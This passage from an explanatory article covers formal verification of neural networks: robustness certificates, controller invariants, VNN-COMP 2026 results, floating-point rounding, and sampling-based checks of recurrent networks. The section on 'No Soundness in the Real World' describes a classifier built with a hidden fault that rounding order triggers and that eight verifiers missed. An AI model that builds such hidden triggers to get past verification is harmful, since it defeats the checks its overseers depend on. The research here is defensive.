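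The label comes from the people who annotated the dataset. If they mistakenly marked a hostile review as positive, a certificate for that label proves that the network outputs that wrong label under every permitted edit. A new review has no label, so the verifier can prove only that the network's prediction stays the same under those edits, not that it is correct.

In some systems, the proof covers only the last stage. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark called safeNLP, which concerns chatbots that must admit to being machines or avoid harmful medical advice. A language model turns each sentence into a vector of 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters classifies it. The proof covers the classifier but not the language model. The benchmark's designers generated reworded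 versions of each sentence and took the smallest box containing their vectors. A proof covers every point in the box, but a rewording they did not generate may lie outside it.

### A controller and its environment

The same competition includes cersyve, a benchmark of safety proofs for controllers. Each task comes with a small network that marks states of the controlled system as safe or unsafe. The verifier must prove that every state marked safe in a given box meets the safety constraints, and that the controller's next action leads from it to a state marked safe. The states marked safe then form an inductive invariant.

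Such a proof does not apply to a system that starts outside the marked states. It also depends on the model of how the system moves, which is built into the network that the verifier checks.

The proof that the cart from the previous section stays between −1 and 1 is correct only for a cart in still air, because the model does not include wind. The controller chooses the action $a=-w/2$, so without wind a cart at position $w$ moves to $w/2$ and never leaves the range. If a steady wind pushes the cart by 0.6 at every step, a cart starting at 0 moves to 0.6, then 0.9, then 1.05, which is outside the range.

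A verifier can allow for such errors by adding a disturbance to the model. If wind can push the position by anything between −0.5 and 0.5, the next position is at most $0.5+0.5=1$, so the range is still an invariant. The certificate then holds for any wind up to that strength.

Real systems need more elaborate models, which researchers often simplify. The competition's LSNC-ReLU benchmark concerns the stability of a drone controller, but it replaces the drone's equations of motion with a shallow ReLU network trained to imitate the drone. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* points out that one method for recurrent controllers assumes full knowledge of the environment, which is rare in complex tasks where the agent sees only part of its surroundings.

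### Test scores and failed proofs

Even a certified accuracy of 100% on a test set would not guarantee anything about the next review a user submits, but it does support a statistical estimate for new inputs. If a verifier certifies 700 out of 1,000 randomly drawn sentences, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that it would certify between 65.7% and 74.3% of all sentences from the same source. This estimate no longer holds if the new sentences come from a different source, or if an attacker picks the original sentence as well as the edits.

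A failed proof does not mean that a counterexample exists. ARC's final box may contain a state that the classifier gets wrong even when no permitted sentence leads to that state. The gap between certified and exhaustive accuracy shows that this happens often.

To show that a property is false, a verifier has to produce an input that violates it. The competition enforces this by running the network on every counterexample a tool submits. A correct answer earns 10 points, an incorrect one loses 150, and "unknown" carries no penalty.

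### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

Most of these proofs treat a network's values as real numbers. Computers round after each operation, so the result can depend on the order of the operations. Take the sum

$$1 + 1 + 16{,}777{,}216 - 16{,}777{,}216$$

in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. From left to right, every intermediate result is exact and the answer is 2. If the hardware starts with $16{,}777{,}216 + 1 + 1$, each 1 disappears in rounding and the answer is 0.

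Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, turned this into an attack on verifiers. They gave a handwritten-digit classifier a neuron that computes $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$. The neuron outputs 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit, and they used this difference to switch on a hidden fault. One version of the network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit.

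The behavior of other versions changed with the order of additions, which depends on the software, the hardware and the number of images processed at once. On a graphics processor running the machine learning library PyTorch, one network was 0.11% accurate when it classified images one at a time and 98.11% accurate when it classified them in batches of ten.

Szász and colleagues ran eight verifiers in ten configurations. Every configuration missed both the precision-dependent fault and the most difficult order-dependent fault. The latter never appeared in the eight environments they tested, although a different order of additions would trigger it.

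The experiment shows that a sound proof about real numbers does not guarantee the behavior of the deployed program, which rounds its calculations. It does not show how often ordinary certified networks fail in use, because its image classifiers were built to deceive. In a network trained without that aim, rounding usually changes the output very little and matters mainly when the proof succeeds by a tiny margin.

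In a recurrent network, rounding errors can also accumulate. Suppose rounding changes the sum inside the ReLU by at most $\rho$ per step. The toy neuron $h_t=\max(0,h_{t-1}+x_t)$ can then be off by as much as $t\rho$ after $t$ steps. The version that keeps half of its old state also halves the old error, so it is never off by more than $2\rho$.

An invariant can tolerate these errors if it leaves a margin for them. For the halving neuron with inputs between −3 and 3, every state in $[0,10]$ leads to a state of at most 8, so the interval remains an invariant even if rounding changes the sum by up to 2. The tightest invariant, $[0,6]$, leaves no margin.

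#### Outward rounding

The verifier itself also computes with rounded numbers. Rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, called outward rounding, keeps the exact result inside the final interval, as in the earlier one-unit example. Xie and Alanwar used outward rounding to recheck most of the certificates they report, though the recheck relies on one assumption about the accuracy of a mathematical software library. They state that their certificates apply to the network in real arithmetic, not to a deployed 32-bit version.

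Szász and colleagues prove that outward rounding also gives valid bounds for the deployed program if the verifier uses the program's precision and follows its exact order of additions. If the order can vary, the bounds may miss some results. In the sum above, a verifier that adds from left to right gets the interval $[2,2]$, which does not contain 0. Finding the order that gives the smallest or largest result is probably NP-hard, so the practical remedy is to fix the order in the deployed program. Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, which limits the rounding error.

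Interval arithmetic bounds an increasing activation function by evaluating it only at the two ends of an interval. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows that SoftSign, which never decreases in exact arithmetic, sometimes decreases in 32-bit arithmetic, so its largest value may lie between the two ends. The paper studies tools that verify the network's program code directly. These tools would account for such effects, but they have so far scaled poorly to large networks.

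#### Proofs that another program can check

Verifiers also contain ordinary programming errors. In the main track of the 2026 competition, 8 of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or reported a violation without a valid counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one such result. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code, came second and had none. NeuralSAT came fourth and had 94. Agate had 955, partly because of a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

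Rounding makes some disagreements between tools hard to settle. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the input constraints, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could be counted as correct. In 2026, inputs had to meet the constraints exactly, and the organisers computed the outputs with a fixed version of the software. A tool still received points for a counterexample whose output missed the forbidden region by at most 0.0001, but that counterexample could not overturn another tool's proof.

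A more thorough solution is for the verifier to write out its proof so that a separate, simpler program can check it. Users then need to trust only the checker. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. Checking the proof would catch errors in the verifier, but the guarantee might still not hold for the deployed network unless the proof also accounted for floating-point arithmetic.

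### Certificates from random samples

Some methods accept a small chance of error to certify more inputs. Zhang and colleagues compared ARC with SAFER, a 2020 method for word substitutions by Ye, Gong and Liu. Like *AdaptDel*, SAFER uses randomised smoothing, but it alters its thousands of copies of the input with random synonyms instead of random deletions. If the most common answer across the copies leads by a wide enough margin, a limited number of substitutions cannot change the outcome.

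The table shows the certified accuracy on IMDB film reviews for two bidirectional LSTMs.

| Training | ARC, 1 substitution | SAFER, 1 substitution | ARC, 2 substitutions | SAFER, 2 substitutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With randomly edited copies | 0.2 | 90.0 | 0.1 | 89.7 |
| ARC training | 82.0 | 87.2 | 79.6 | 86.7 |

SAFER certified more reviews in every comparison and did best on the network that ARC could hardly certify. It never computes bounds inside the network, so wide boxes are not a problem.

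Zhang and colleagues nevertheless consider the two kinds of figures not comparable. They ran SAFER at a 1% significance level, so a review that is not robust has up to a 1% chance of being certified. SAFER's certificates also apply to the majority vote, not to a single run of the LSTM. ARC's certificates apply to the LSTM itself, and they cover deletions and duplications as well as substitutions.

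### Learning an automaton from the network

*Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2020) uses sampling to check requirements on sequences of any length. The networks read words over a finite alphabet and accept or reject each one. A finite automaton specifies which words the network may accept. For example, a network that recognises XML documents may have to reject any document in which an opening tag has no later closing tag.

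The method builds a second automaton that imitates the network, and repeats these steps:

1. A learning algorithm called L* runs the network on chosen words and builds a small automaton from the answers.
2. A standard model checker searches for a word that this automaton accepts but the specification forbids.
3. If there is such a word, the method runs the network on it. If the network accepts the word, the method reports a counterexample. Otherwise the learned automaton was wrong, and L* uses the word to correct it.
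4. If there is no such word, the method draws random words and looks for one that the network accepts but the learned automaton rejects. L* uses any such word to correct the automaton. If none turns up, the method declares the property satisfied.

Every counterexample is real because the network itself has accepted the forbidden word. A positive verdict gives only a statistical guarantee. The model checker has proved that the learned automaton accepts no forbidden word, so the network and the automaton disagree on any forbidden word that the network accepts. The random test limits how common such words can be.

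Suppose they make up at least a share $\varepsilon$ of all random words. The chance that $N$ random words include none of them is at most

$$(1-\varepsilon)^N \le e^{-\varepsilon N}$$

Khmelnitsky and colleagues allowed a share of 0.0005 and a 0.0005 risk of a wrong verdict, which requires about 15,200 words for a single test. Their formula gives about 16,600 words for the first test and about 1,400 more for each later one, because each test is another chance for a wrong verdict.

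The guarantee depends on how the method generates random words. It adds letters one at a time and stops with a fixed probability after each. If that probability is 0.1, only about 0.003% of the words have 100 letters or more. The network could accept every forbidden word that long without violating the guarantee. So although the method has no length limit, it provides almost no assurance about very long inputs.

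The researchers tested it on 138 specifications and 30 LSTMs with up to 600 hidden units per layer, with a limit of ten minutes per case. They compared it with random testing alone and with a method that learns a full automaton before checking the specification.

| Method | Cases with a mistake found | Average time (seconds) | Average length of counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 122 | 92 | 111 |
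| Learning first, then checking | 30 | 444 | 7 |
| Property-directed verification | 109 | 21 | 11 |

Random testing found slightly more mistakes, but short counterexamples are easier to understand. They can also reveal a family of errors. In one case, the network wrongly accepted the word "abcee", and "abce" formed a loop in the learned automaton. The researchers repeated this loop up to 100 times before the final "e", and the network wrongly accepted all 100 words. They found similar families for 81 of the 109 counterexamples.

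### How often a requirement holds

A verdict of "violated" is the same whether a network fails on one input in a million or on half of them. Quantitative verification measures the proportion of inputs on which it fails. *PREMAP* (2024) defines a quantitative property by a set of inputs $I$, a set of permitted outputs $O$ and a proportion $p$. The property holds if at least a proportion $p$ of the inputs in $I$, measured by volume, lead to outputs in $O$.

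Suppose the toy neuron starts at 0, receives one input between −3 and 3, and must stay at or below 2. It violates the requirement for inputs above 2, so the requirement holds for five sixths of the inputs. Bounds on the output alone cannot prove this. The verifier needs an under-approximation of the safe inputs, which is a set containing only inputs that meet the requirement. If it proves that all inputs from −3 to 1.5 are safe, the requirement holds for at least 75% of the inputs.

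In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) also search for regions that are certainly unsafe. In the example, proving that inputs from 2.5 to 3 are unsafe would show that at most 91.7% of inputs are safe. The method therefore gives a guaranteed range for the probability of safety, which narrows as it divides the input space more finely.

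*Qualitative and Quantitative Model Checking Against Recurrent Neural Networks* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that checks temporal requirements on recurrent networks. The tool tracks polyhedra through the network to decide whether a requirement always holds for input sequences up to a chosen length. It also uses random sampling to estimate how often the requirement holds.

A recurrent controller's action depends on its memory as well as its current observation. RNN-ProVe, the method of *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore fixes an observation and estimates the share of hidden states that lead to a forbidden action. Computing this share exactly is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting the solutions of any NP problem. Sampling hidden states uniformly from a box would include some that no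 sequence of observations can produce, so RNN-ProVe collects hidden states from the controller's own runs and trains a classifier to recognise feasible ones. The estimate has stated error and confidence bounds, but its accuracy depends on the classifier, and a different environment could produce hidden states that the classifier has never seen.

As with the sampling test on the simulated chemical reactor, a low failure rate offers less protection against an attacker, who will search for the rare inputs that fail.

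### The size of verified networks

The LSTMs that ARC certified have 100 hidden units, and the recurrent controllers that Hosseini and colleagues proved safe over unlimited time have at most 32 per layer. The largest network in the 2026 competition, the image classifier VGGNet-16, has 138 million parameters. A language model with a trillion parameters is about 7,000 times as large.

The difficulty of verification depends on the size of the perturbation as well as the number of parameters. Some of the VGGNet-16 tasks allow a single pixel to change, while others allow changes to all 150,528 input values. Xie and Alanwar note that verifiers for transformers have handled models the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, but their own certificates for unlimited contexts cover small state space models.

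Interest in verification is growing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight participating teams, and 13 tools competed a year later. Recurrent networks have hardly featured. Ladner and colleagues describe the networks in 26 of the 30 benchmarks from 2026, and none is recurrent or a state space model. The other four have no description yet, although the names of two suggest variants of ACAS Xu, a set of feed-forward networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. Even the networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft parts from sensor readings are convolutional, with a fixed time window.

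At least three of the competing tools (α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and NNV) can handle recurrent networks, so the competition could include such networks. Until it does, researchers have to compare methods for recurrent networks using separate experiments that differ in their networks, perturbations and time limits.
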